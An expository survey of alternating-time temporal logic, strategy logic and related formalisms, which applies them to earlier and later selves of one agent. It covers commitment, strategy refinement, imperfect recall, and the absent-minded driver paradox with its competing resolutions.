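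They also considered least-commitment strategies, which prescribe moves only where the goal requires them. For a goal with X, such a strategy prescribes a move only in the current state. Player 1 could then no longer plan for the states beyond the junction, so the formula about the junction would be false. The result still differs from ordinary ATL, however, because a goal with G requires a strategy for every later step, which keeps ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p false at q1.

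The alternative is to specify the release in the formula itself. Ågotnes and colleagues proposed two notations:

- ⟨⟨A/θ⟩⟩ψ means that A has a strategy that guarantees ψ if A follows it until θ becomes true and then gives it up.
- ⟨⟨↓A⟩⟩ commits the players in A to a strategy, and ⟨⟨↑A⟩⟩ releases them.

With the second notation, a formula can include an escape clause:

⟨⟨↓A⟩⟩G((φ ∨ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬φ) → ⟨⟨↑A⟩⟩G⟨⟨B⟩⟩F ψ)

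Coalition A commits to a strategy until φ is true or can never become true. After A is released from this commitment, coalition B will always be able to achieve ψ.

Ågotnes and colleagues acknowledged a difficulty with ⟨⟨A/θ⟩⟩. If θ is about the future, it may be true only because A is following its strategy, so releasing A once θ is true could make θ false. For example, suppose a reviewer's commitment ends as soon as "the review will arrive on time" is true. This may be true on Monday only because the reviewer is committed to writing on Tuesday, so ending the commitment on Monday could make the review late.

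Agents can also commit to doing something later. Bob is still working with Alex when Chris, a third researcher, asks him to write a paper. Bob can't accept yet, but he can promise to start once he and Alex have finished, and not to make the same promise to anyone else. He can make this new commitment because it is consistent with the old one, although Ågotnes and colleagues noted that this kind of consistency is hard to define precisely.

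### Choosing again while the others keep their strategies

ATL releases all the players at an inner modality, including those whom it doesn't mention. In ATL with strategy contexts, players keep their strategies until the formula gives them new ones or releases them. The context is the record of who is following what. The readings differ on ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩G p, another example from the 2008 paper. This is what each player does at the inner modality:

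| Reading | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | may do anything | chooses a new strategy | chooses a strategy |
| Irrevocable strategies | keeps its strategy | keeps its strategy | chooses a strategy |
| Strategy contexts | keeps its strategy | chooses a new strategy | chooses a strategy |

Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, write the new modality as ⟨·A·⟩. With f as the current context, its truth condition is:

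In a strategy context f, ⟨·A·⟩φ is true if the players in A have strategies g such that φ is true in every outcome where they follow g and any other players with strategies in f keep following those strategies. Inside φ, this combination of strategies is the new context.

*On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) points out that the context generally grows as the evaluation moves inward and more players receive strategies. Releasing all the players just before ⟨·A·⟩ gives the ordinary ATL modality. Laroussinie and Markey prove that every formula containing the release operator has an equivalent without it, so the operator is only a convenience.

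In one of their examples, a server controls access to a resource that several clients want to use:

⟨·server·⟩G(no two clients have access at once ∧ each client i can ensure access: ⟨·i·⟩F accessᵢ)

The server keeps to a single policy, under which each client can get access. If the server is an earlier self and the clients are later ones, the formula means that the earlier self can set rules under which each later self could still get a turn. In ATL, the inner modalities would drop the server's policy, so each client would need a way to get access whatever the server did.

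Another of their examples shows that strategy contexts make distinctions that even ATL* can't. In each of two games, players 1 and 2 move at the same time in a state with two exits, marked r and s. In the smaller game, each of player 1's moves leaves player 2 with a choice between staying and leaving by one particular exit. In the larger game, player 1 also has a move that lets player 2 leave by either exit. The following formula is true only in the larger game:

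⟨·1·⟩(⟨·2·⟩X r ∧ ⟨·2·⟩X s)

No ATL* formula distinguishes the starting states of the two games. If we write this formula with ATL modalities, the outer modality has no effect, because the inner ones discard player 1's move.

The same pattern applies to the reviewer. The formula ⟨·now·⟩(⟨·later·⟩F good ∧ ⟨·later·⟩F none) is true at the offer in variant 1, because *now* can accept and leave the rest to *later*. With ATL modalities it is false, because *later* can't get a good review if *now* might decline.

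In strategy logic, binding a player to a new strategy also replaces its old one and leaves the other players' strategies in force. Whether a later self is free or bound is therefore visible in the formula:

∃x (a,x) G ∃y (a,y) X p

∃x (a,x) G X p

In the upper formula, a may switch to a new strategy y at any point, and the formula is true at q1, as in ATL. The lower formula is false at q1. It has no second binding, so a keeps to x and would have to get the resource at every step.

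Ågotnes and colleagues objected on conceptual grounds to letting an agent replace its own strategy. Two occurrences of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in a formula seem to refer to the one strategy that a will actually carry out, whereas the two uses of x in an ordinary logical formula such as ∃x(A(x) ∧ ∃x B(x)) need not refer to the same thing. For example, an operating system that changed its algorithm while running might lose the guarantee that its designer proved. The objection is weaker when a different self makes the second choice, because two selves can have two strategies. In that case, it is a reason to give the two selves different names in the formula.

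A later self who chooses a new strategy may still have to take account of the past. In *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2010), Mogavero, Murano and Vardi extend ATL* so that the truth of a formula during a play depends on what has already happened as well as on what can happen next. Agents can then "relent", that is, change their goals and strategies in response to that history. In ordinary ATL*, each new modality is evaluated from the current state, without regard to the history.

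### Refining a strategy without cancelling it

A strategy that always prescribes exactly one move leaves nothing for a later self to decide. A looser strategy might allow several moves and let the later self choose among them. For example, someone who plans to spend at most $50 a day can still decide each morning what to buy.

In Chareton and colleagues' Updatable Strategy Logic (USL), an agent can adopt a new strategy while remaining bound by earlier ones. A choice in this logic is a set of possible next states. The binding (a ▷ x) adds strategy x to any strategies that agent a is already following, and the next state must then belong to every set they prescribe. This works as long as the strategies are coherent, which means that their choices always overlap. If a new choice contradicts earlier ones, the earlier ones take priority, so a formula requiring both is false. Giving priority to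 the new choice would amount to cancelling the old strategy, and USL has a separate operator for that, the unbinder.

Strategy logic and USL therefore offer two ways to formalise "a can always achieve p":

∃x (a,x) G ∃y (a,y) X p

∃x (a ▷ x) G ∃y (a ▷ y) X p

The strategy logic formula expresses a one-shot ability, in which agent a can choose when to achieve p but may lose the ability by using it. The USL formula requires y to be compatible with x, so it expresses a sustainable ability, which a still has after using it.

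Chareton and colleagues compare the two abilities in two small models. The first has the same structure as the resource example. The agent can stay in s₀ indefinitely, but to make p true it has to move to s₁ and then to s₂, and from s₂ it can never make p true again. Its ability is one-shot, so only the strategy logic formula is true. In the second model, the choice c₁ keeps the play in s₀ or s₁ without determining which. The choice c₂ is compatible with c₁ in both states and makes p true in the next state. The agent can follow the strategy of always choosing c₁, add c₂ whenever it wants p, and then return to c₁ alone. This ability is sustainable, so the USL formula is true.

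The USL formula guarantees that the agent keeps the ability because y only narrows what x allows. Any play that results from adding y was already possible under x, and the outer G requires the agent to have the ability in every state of every play under x. When y replaces x instead, the new play may leave the states that G covers, as it does when the agent goes from q1 to q2.

A stronger property is sustainable control, where a can always decide whether p will be true or false in the next state:

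∃x (a ▷ x) G(∃y (a ▷ y) X p ∧ ∃y (a ▷ y) X ¬p)

This formula is never true in a deterministic model, where one choice from each player fixes the next state. Chareton and colleagues prove that USL is strictly more expressive than strategy logic, which can't express sustainable control even on models with looser choices. The proof uses an infinite sequence of formulas, each letting a choose between p and ¬p one more time than the one before. *A Logic with Revocable and Refinable Strategies* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2015) develops the system further and adds a way to say that two of these looser strategies are equal, which lets formulas pick out the strategies that leave no choice open.

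In *Nondeterministic Strategies and their Refinement in Strategy Logic* (2020), De Giacomo, Maubert and Murano use strategies that prescribe a set of allowed moves after each history. They add the statement y ⪯ x ("y refines x") to strategy logic, which is true when, after every possible continuation of the play, y allows only moves that x also allows.

In one of their examples, an electric truck carries rocks from point A to point B, where the supply must never run out, and sometimes needs to recharge at point C. Let A, placed before a temporal operator, mean "in every outcome of the strategies in force". The formula is

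∃x (truck,x) A G(¬empty ∧ ∃y (y ⪯ x ∧ (truck,y) A F reload))

The truck has a delivery plan x that keeps point B supplied, and at any time it can refine x into a plan y that reaches the charger. Because y allows only moves that x allows, point B stays supplied even during the detour. Without the condition y ⪯ x, the truck could get to the charger by abandoning its deliveries.

In both logics, a later choice has to fit within an earlier strategy. In USL this happens automatically, because a new strategy is added to the old ones unless the formula removes them. De Giacomo and colleagues keep the usual rule that a new strategy replaces the old one, so when y replaces x, the formula has to state that y refines x.

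An earlier plan that leaves two results possible doesn't always allow the later self to choose between them. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two actions and a plan that allows both. In one game, the system's action alone determines whether p stays true forever, so the system can get either result by refining its plan to a single action. In another game, p stays true only if the system and its environment choose the same action. Both results are possible under the plan, but the system can't force either one because it doesn't know what the environment will choose.

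An earlier self might want to secure a result while leaving its successors as much freedom as possible. De Giacomo and colleagues call a plan maximally permissive if it achieves the goal and no plan that allows more moves does. By this definition, there are two such plans for an undivided reviewer who wants the editor to get some review in variant 1:

- Allow both accepting and declining, but require writing after acceptance.
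- Require declining, but allow both writing and idling after acceptance.

Both plans are maximal because the definition compares the moves allowed after every history, including histories the plan itself rules out. Under the second plan, the reviewer never accepts, so the later self never gets to use the freedom it is given. If the definition compared the plays each plan allows, the first would count as more permissive, because it allows two plays and the second allows one. But by that measure, some goals have no most permissive plan. In the resource example, a plan for reaching q2 can let the agent stay at q1 up to any fixed number of times, but not forever, so another plan always allows one more stay.

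The table below compares the treatments of a later self. Its last column shows whether a can always get the resource at q1, as worked out from the definitions using the corresponding formula in each logic.

| Semantics | What happens to the earlier strategy | Later self | Verdict at q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | every player drops it | free | true |
| Strategy contexts, or rebinding in strategy logic | a player who chooses again replaces it, and the others keep theirs | free | true |
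| Irrevocable strategies | it stays in force | bound | false |
| Least-commitment strategies | it stays in force where the goal requires it | released when the goal no longer requires it | false |
| Commit and release operators | it stays in force until the formula releases the player | released on a condition | true if the release comes just before the inner choice |
| Updatable Strategy Logic, without unbinding | it stays in force, and new strategies add to it | free within limits | false |
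| Strategy logic with refinement | a stricter version replaces it | free within limits | false |

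## What if a later self has forgotten or cannot see what an earlier self knew?

Every player so far has seen the current state of the game, so *later* has always known whether *now* accepted, paid the deposit or used the lock. Real later selves often know less. For example, someone who reads a paper today and writes the review next week may remember that one of its proofs contains an error, but not which one.

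The modeller gives each player a relation that holds between two states if the player can't tell them apart. The player must have the same moves in both states, or it could tell them apart by its moves. Two histories look the same to a player if they are equally long and their states look the same at every step.

A uniform strategy prescribes the same move in situations that the player can't tell apart. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, define the four standard kinds of strategy as follows:

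| Information | Recall | The move may depend on | It must be the same in |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | imperfect | the current state | (no restriction) |
| perfect | perfect | the whole history | (no restriction) |
| imperfect | imperfect | the current state | states that look the same |
| imperfect | perfect | the whole history | histories that look the same |

"Imperfect recall" here means that the player uses a memoryless strategy. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026), uniform memoryless strategies are a standard choice and are directly relevant to practical verification tools. Uniform strategies with perfect recall are more realistic for many agents, but they make model checking ATL under imperfect information undecidable, as *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011)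 shows.

Memory can change the truth value of an ATL formula when agents have imperfect information, but not when they have perfect information. *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) gives an example. A man at a shooting gallery wants to hit a rubber duck that is in one of two closed cells. He can shoot left, shoot right, or look inside for a moment before the cells close again. If he remembers what he saw, he can look first and then shoot at the correct cell. Without memory, he is in the same situation after looking as before, and can't tell whether he has already looked (a case of absentmindedness). A memoryless strategy therefore makes him either look forever or shoot at a cell he chose blindly.

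Memory also lets players combine observations from different times. In another of Bulling and Jamroga's examples, two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a ring of three positions. Each robot is unable to tell two of the positions apart, and the pair is different for each robot. With memory, they can still bring the carriage to a chosen position and keep it there, which no memoryless strategy achieves. One robot pushes for three steps while the other waits, and then both know where the carriage is.

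### Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

*A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, 2015) describes a game in which a player has a winning strategy but cannot find it. Bob secretly chooses 0 or 1. Anne then chooses 0 or 1 and wins if her number matches his.

Suppose Bob has chosen 0. Anne has a winning strategy, which is to choose 0. She even knows that she has one, because she would also have one if Bob had chosen 1. But she doesn't know which strategy it is. With K for "Anne knows that", Belardinelli writes these two facts as

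K⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩F win is true, and ⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩K F win is false.

Philosophers call knowing that a strategy exists *de dicto* knowledge and knowing which strategy it is *de re* knowledge. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) points out that only *de re* knowledge ensures an agent can carry out the strategy. In an example from *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), the British learn from an intelligence report that they have a strategy to save a convoy, but they still don't know what it is.

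The modality ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ therefore has two common readings under imperfect information:

- **Objective ability:** the players in A have uniform strategies that guarantee the goal in every outcome from the actual current state.
- **Subjective ability:** they have uniform strategies that guarantee it in every outcome from every state that at least one of them can't tell apart from the current one.

After Bob has chosen, Anne has the objective ability to win but not the subjective one. Objective ability is enough for an agent that receives its strategy from someone else, as in Bulling and Jamroga's examples of a robot running its manufacturer's program and a student following a supervisor's hint. An agent that has to work out what to do needs subjective ability. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) compares finding such a strategy to playing a card game,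 where a player must find a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold.

If *later* only carries out instructions that *now* left, objective ability may be what matters. If *later* has to decide for itself, the useful question is whether it can identify the right move.

### Passing on a plan step by step

With perfect information, the ability to reach p is equivalent to a chain of one-step abilities:

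⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p ↔ p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p

Player a can reach p if and only if p is already true or a has a move after which it can still reach p. The backward computation uses this equivalence to add one layer of states at a time. The equivalence also means that later selves can continue a plan without any information from earlier ones. Today's self only has to move to a state from which the remaining selves can reach the goal, because they can see that state and work out the rest of the plan themselves.

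With imperfect information, the equivalence can fail in both directions. In Anne's game, before Bob has chosen, ⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩X⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩F win is true on the objective reading, because Anne will have a winning move whatever he chooses. But ⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩F win is false, because a uniform strategy must prescribe the same number in both cases, and no single number wins in both.

Belardinelli also describes a version in which Anne makes the first choice herself but can't see it when she makes the second. She can guarantee a win by planning to choose 0 both times, so ⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩F win is true at the start. But ⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩X⟨⟨Anne⟩⟩F win is false on the subjective reading. For the inner formula to hold after she chooses 0, the same strategy must also win from the state she would have reached by choosing 1, and no single number wins in both states. If *now* makes the first choice and *later* makes the second, they can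 win as a coalition, but *now* can't put *later* in a position where it knows how to win on its own.

Bulling and Jamroga show which directions hold for a single player a. In the table, "plan to steps" means that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p implies p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p, and "steps to plan" means that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p implies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p.

| Kind of ability | Plan to steps | Steps to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | holds | holds |
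| Objective, with or without memory | holds | can fail |
| Subjective, memoryless | can fail | can fail |
| Subjective, with memory | can fail | holds |

The man at the shooting gallery shows why going from steps to plan can fail for subjective memoryless ability. Looking is a good first step, because afterwards he can adopt the strategy "shoot left" or "shoot right", whichever is correct, and know that it will succeed. But no memoryless strategy contains both looking and the correct shot, because he faces the same closed cells both times. With memory, he can join the two strategies, and Bulling and Jamroga note that this always works for subjective ability.

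It is more surprising that plan to steps fails for subjective ability *with* memory, because an agent that remembers everything should know, halfway through a successful plan, how to finish it.

### The shell game

Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, trace the problem to the way ATL* evaluates nested modalities. Their main example is a two-player shell game. The shuffler puts a ball in the left or right shell while the guesser watches, and then turns the shells over. The guesser picks a shell and wins if the ball is in it.

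| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the shuffler places the ball | open-left or open-right |
| Open-left | the shuffler closes the shells | closed-left |
| Open-right | the shuffler closes the shells | closed-right |
| Closed-left | the guesser picks a shell | win if left, lose if right |
| Closed-right | the guesser picks a shell | win if right, lose if left |

The guesser can tell the open states apart but not the closed ones. The verdicts below use subjective ability and perfect recall.

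At the start, ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is true. The history through open-left looks different from the one through open-right, so a uniform strategy can prescribe "left" after one and "right" after the other.

The formula ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is false at closed-left. The standard semantics evaluates it as if the game had begun in that state, so the guesser's history contains only closed-left. The guesser cannot distinguish closed-left from closed-right, and neither pick wins in both states.

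The shuffler can bring about closed-left by placing the ball on the left and closing the shells. At the start, this formula is therefore true as well:

⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win

So the guesser can win whatever the shuffler does, yet the shuffler can bring about a state in which the guesser lacks that ability. *Agents With Truly Perfect Recall in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, 2014) describes a variant with the same result, in which the shuffler can move the ball between the open shells until either player calls a stop.

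The guesser seems to forget only because the inner modality discards the guesser's earlier observations and starts a new record, although the strategies it quantifies over have perfect recall from then on. Bulling and colleagues explain that ATL* inherited this feature from an older logic of computer programs, which was based on the assumption that a program's future behaviour depends only on its current state. This assumption keeps evaluation simple, but it doesn't suit agents whose knowledge depends on how they reached their current state.

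The inner guesser is, in effect, someone who arrives after the shells have closed. This gives the wrong result for one continuing player, but it may be right for an agent divided into selves, since the self who picks a shell might know nothing of what its predecessor saw.

### Evaluating formulas on histories

Bulling and colleagues repair the semantics by evaluating each formula at a position k on a play, so that everything before k remains available. They call the result truly perfect recall. The new truth condition is:

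The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at position k of a play if the players in A have uniform strategies that guarantee ψ from k onwards after every history that at least one of them can't tell apart from the actual one.

After the history start, open-left, closed-left, the guesser can now rule out closed-right, because it would have seen the ball go into the right shell if that were the state. So ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is true after this history, and the formula about the shuffler becomes false.

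The repair makes no difference if players have perfect information, since they always know the state anyway. Bulling and colleagues prove that it also makes no difference to objective ability. In outline, the reason is that objective ability only concerns plays that continue the actual history. These plays share the same past, so remembering it doesn't help a player tell them apart.

For subjective ability, the repair changes the logic, whether a coalition's knowledge means what every member knows, what is common knowledge among them, or what they would know by pooling their information. Each semantics can distinguish some models that the other can't. Every formula that is valid under the standard semantics is also valid under the repaired one. Bulling and colleagues find the same forgetting, and a similar difference between the two semantics, when strategies are irrevocable.

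*A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) also evaluates ATL* formulas on histories, with objective, subjective and common-knowledge readings.

Even a player with truly perfect recall doesn't remember its own moves, as a person normally would, because histories in these models record only states. Suppose a single player chooses between two buttons. One leads to a win two steps later and the other to a loss, but the states in between look the same to the player. The player can ensure a win by pressing the correct button. One step later, ⟨⟨player⟩⟩X win is false on the subjective reading, because the player doesn't remember which button it pressed. Bulling and colleagues regard this as a technical matter, because the modeller can record the last moves in the state and specify who can observe them.

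### What one self leaves to the next

The modeller therefore has to decide what a later self inherits from earlier ones. An extension of the review example, worked out here from the definitions, shows how much this decision matters.

The paper has two proofs. A third player, the author, makes an error in one of them. *Now* has agreed to review the paper, reads it and discovers where the error is. *Later* has time to write about only one proof, and the review is good if it covers the one with the error. When *later* has to write, the two possible situations look the same to it. The formula in question, at the start, is

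⟨⟨now,later⟩⟩F good

- **A self that sees only the present state.** *Later* must cover the same proof wherever the error is, and the author might have made it in the other one. The formula is false, even though *now* knows the answer.
- **A self that inherits all observations.** *Later* can tell apart the same histories as *now*. It covers the first proof after one history and the second after the other, so the formula is true.
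- **A self that inherits a note.** *Now* writes "1" or "2", and *later* sees the note but not the error. *Now* can write the number of the proof with the error and *later* can cover the proof with that number. The formula is true.

Adding a note makes a false claim about the two selves' ability true, even though *later* still can't see the error and has no new moves.

Perfect recall can give a later self memories it should not have. In the split structure, *later* is a player from the start and waits while *now* acts. If *later* can tell the reading states apart and its strategies may use the whole history, it remembers what it observed while waiting. To represent a later self who did not observe the earlier states, the modeller must make those states indistinguishable to *later* as well.

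With full inheritance, the earlier result holds again, and the selves together can force exactly what the whole agent could. The proof cuts the whole agent's strategy into pieces, which are still uniform if every self can tell apart the same histories as the whole agent and if situations that the whole agent couldn't tell apart always belong to the same self. Without full inheritance, dividing an agent can reduce what its selves can force, even when they all cooperate.

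A note must also be long enough. If the paper had three proofs and *now* could leave only "1" or "2", *later* would have at most two responses, and the author might make the error in the proof that neither response covers. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) similarly studies strategies with limited memory, which fall between full recall and none. It finds that in some games with imperfect information, no finite memory is enough.

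### Trusting the note

The coalition formula is true with the note because *now* and *later* follow a joint strategy in which the number has an agreed meaning, but *later* may not know that meaning. Suppose the error is in the first proof and the note says "1". On the subjective reading, ⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good is still false, because *now* could also have written "1" when the error was in the second proof, and *later* can't rule this out. Truly perfect recall doesn't help, since *later* never saw the error. On the objective reading, ⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good is true, but it would be true even without the note, because whichever proof has the error, one of *later*'s two moves leads to a good review.

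The modeller could restrict *now* to writing true notes, so that *later* could infer from them where the error is. Alternatively, the model can include knowledge of strategies. Huang and van der Meyden (2014) record in each state which strategy every agent is using, so that formulas can express what one agent *would* know if it knew another's strategy. If *later* knew that *now* always writes the correct number, it would know which proof to cover.

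Belardinelli uses a related idea for a single agent, Anne, who is assumed to know her own strategy. After planning to choose 0 twice, she can therefore rule out having chosen 1. If she also has perfect memory, this assumption restores a version of the step-by-step equivalence for goals that don't mention abilities.

An earlier self may also want its successor to know less, though hiding how to do something doesn't guarantee that the successor won't do it. In a voting example from Bulling and colleagues, a coercer wants to punish a voter for supporting the wrong candidate. The voter can refuse to hand over proof of the vote, so the coercer can't make the punishment depend on it. Similarly, suppose *now* sets a new password for a games website, knowing that *later* won't remember it and that the site allows only one attempt. Then ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨later⟩⟩F play is true on the subjective reading,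 because *later* won't know how to get in. But ⟨⟨now⟩⟩G ¬play is false, because *later* might guess the password.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the usual ATL semantics requires uniform strategies only from the players in the coalition A, while everyone else may act as if they saw and remembered everything. A forgetful *later* can therefore count as an all-knowing opponent when the formula is about *now* alone. In one of their examples, player 2 can make q false only by making different moves in states that look the same to it. Player 1 can keep q true forever if player 2 has to use a uniform memoryless strategy, but not under the usual semantics.

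Zhang and colleagues specify each player's information and recall in the model, so they apply whether or not a formula names that player. The modeller can then give *now* a full memory and *later* none. In the usual semantics, the same forgetful self might be limited to uniform strategies in one part of a formula but not in another.

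## What if the selves cannot tell which of them is acting?

A forgetful reviewer still knows that a week has passed and that someone has already read the paper. An absentminded player may not know whether it is the earlier self or the later one, like the man at the shooting gallery who couldn't tell whether he had already looked.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Someone sits in a bar, planning the drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Passing both means a night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first.

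The driver therefore needs one rule for both exits. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the best deterministic plan is to continue. But the driver can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

V(p) = (1 − p)·0 + p(1 − p)·4 + p²·1 = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

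The driver has to make a separate random choice at each exit. If the driver tossed a coin once in the bar and followed the result at both exits, they would do the same thing twice and never get home. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that a single decision maker without absentmindedness never gains by randomising, a result they credit to Isbell's 1957 work.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. On arriving at an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would then be worth ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, and continuing only 1, so the driver wants to change the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. But a driver who reasons this way would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit, and it is better to continue after all, which brings the driver back to the original plan and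 the same reason to change it.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Out of every five exits the driver comes to, three are therefore first exits, which suggests a belief of 3/5 in being at the first. Now let the driver choose a new probability p for this exit and any later one. The new plan is worth

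3/5·(4p − 3p²) + 2/5·(p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3. The driver planned to continue two times out of three but now prefers to continue only one time out of three. The driver wants the same thing throughout, whereas the reviewer's selves disagreed because they weighed effort and reward differently.

The driver's plan seems to rise in value from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 on the road, even though the plan hasn't changed. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein discuss this observation by Grove and Halpern. In the bar, the driver would regard 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an exit he would refuse the same offer. The value rises because trips past the first exit contain two decisions, so they count twice in the driver's beliefs, and these trips have higher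 payoffs.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, separate this effect from the change of plan. In their example, a $30 lottery ticket has a one in four chance of winning $100, so it loses $5 on average. Half the time, the passenger reaches a second stop, where the same ticket has an even chance of winning and gains $20 on average. A passenger who can't tell the stops apart should buy at both, for an average gain of $5, even though the ticket is a bad buy at the first stop.

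### Controlling only the present move

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a way to avoid the conflict, which they call the modified multiself approach. The self at an exit controls only the present move. It assumes that any other self, earlier or later, follows the original plan. With the best plan and a belief of 3/5, the two moves are worth

- exit: 3/5·0 + 2/5·4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5·(1/3·4 + 2/3·1) + 2/5·1 = 1.6

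Both moves are worth the same, so any mixture of them is worth the same too, and the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. No other plan is stable in this sense, because exiting now would be better if the other self were more likely to continue, and continuing would be better if it were less likely to.

For a plan p, the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), the slope of V divided by the average number of exits reached per trip. So a change at a single exit looks attractive on the road exactly when a small change to the whole plan would have looked attractive in the bar. This is the idea behind Piccione and Rubinstein's general result that an optimal plan is always modified multiself consistent.

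The calculation depends on how the driver forms beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an alternative that divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits on it. The driver then believes with probability 2/3 that this is the first exit. Continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the plan is no longer stable. These beliefs can also lead to bad bets. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone will make one decision or two identical ones. At each decision, the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, and so accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if there is one decision and loses $1 if there are two. With two decisions the person takes the bet twice, so the overall result is equally likely to be a gain of $1.10 or a loss of $2.

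It is also odd to justify a plan by showing that every move is equally good. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an online encyclopedia entry, makes this complaint on behalf of logical decision theory, whose supporters choose the best policy as if from the outset. They calculate 2/3 in the bar and see no need for a different calculation on the road.

### How much does the driver control?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but deny that there is any paradox. At one exit, the driver can determine only what happens there. The driver also knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. The two moves can be coordinated only in the bar, before the trip. On this view, the calculation that gave 1/3 wrongly assumes that the driver at one exit also controls what happens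 at the other. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) uses a somewhat different analysis but similarly concludes that the driver only appears to have a reason to abandon the plan.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that the fault lies in the model, because no information set should contain two decisions on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) likewise works with games in which no path visits an information set twice, and calls this the Heraclitus property. It adds that a story about an absentminded person can be coherent even if a model that lacks this property is not.

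Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, takes a position between controlling one move and controlling the whole future. He lets a self change its present move and its behaviour in situations that the original plan would never reach. Everywhere else, later selves keep to the plan, because they have no way of knowing that anything has changed. His example involves ordinary forgetting:

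1. A person can take 3 at once, or take 2 and watch a fair coin toss.
2. After seeing the result, the person can stop and keep the 2, or give it up to play on.
3. A person who plays on forgets the result and then chooses left or right. Left is worth 5 after heads, right is worth 6 after tails, and a wrong choice is worth 0.

The best plan, worth 4 on average, is to watch the toss, stop after heads, play on after tails and then choose right. After heads, the person might want to play on and choose left, to get 5 instead of 2. But the later self would see nothing unusual, assume the toss came up tails, and choose right. Battigalli therefore argues that the person has no reason to change the plan. He proves that every optimal plan is stable in his sense, but some worse plans are too. One is to play on only after heads and then choose left, which is worth 3.5.

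Piccione and Rubinstein reply that all these proposals add assumptions to a model that doesn't contain them. The assumptions may be reasonable, but others are too:

- **Against Battigalli**, they describe an officer who can see a battlefield but can't describe it to the artillery. The officer can still send an order to fire. In the same way, someone may forget a long report and remember its conclusion.
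- **Against Gilboa**, they point out that his game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2, which the driver can't achieve. They also doubt that anyone would picture the drive as a game between two such agents.
- **Against Aumann, Hart and Perry**, they ask why a driver who changes the rule now should be sure of not doing the same in identical circumstances a few minutes later.

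If a change of rule applies to the present exit and any later one, the stable plan is different. The best new probability for a driver who has been following plan p is (4 − 3p)/6, which equals p only at 4/9. A third possibility is that the present choice is evidence about what the driver does at every exit, including one already passed. In that case, changing the rule now has the same effect as changing it in the bar.

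| The driver takes a new rule to apply to | Stable probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| the present exit only | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| the present exit and any later one | 4/9 | about 1.19 |
| every exit, including one already passed | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Piccione and Rubinstein think that a driver who can commit to the best plan from the bar should obviously follow it. They leave open how a driver who can reconsider at an exit should reason about the other exit.

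### One player for each exit

Dividing the driver into one ATL player per exit gives a wrong answer of another kind. (The results here and in the discussion of shared strategies below are derived from the standard definitions.) Let *first* choose at the first exit and *second* at the second. At the start, the following formula is true:

⟨⟨first,second⟩⟩F home

*First* continues and *second* exits, which guarantees a payoff of 4. But a driver modelled as one player and limited to uniform memoryless strategies has to make the same move at both exits, so ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩F home is false.

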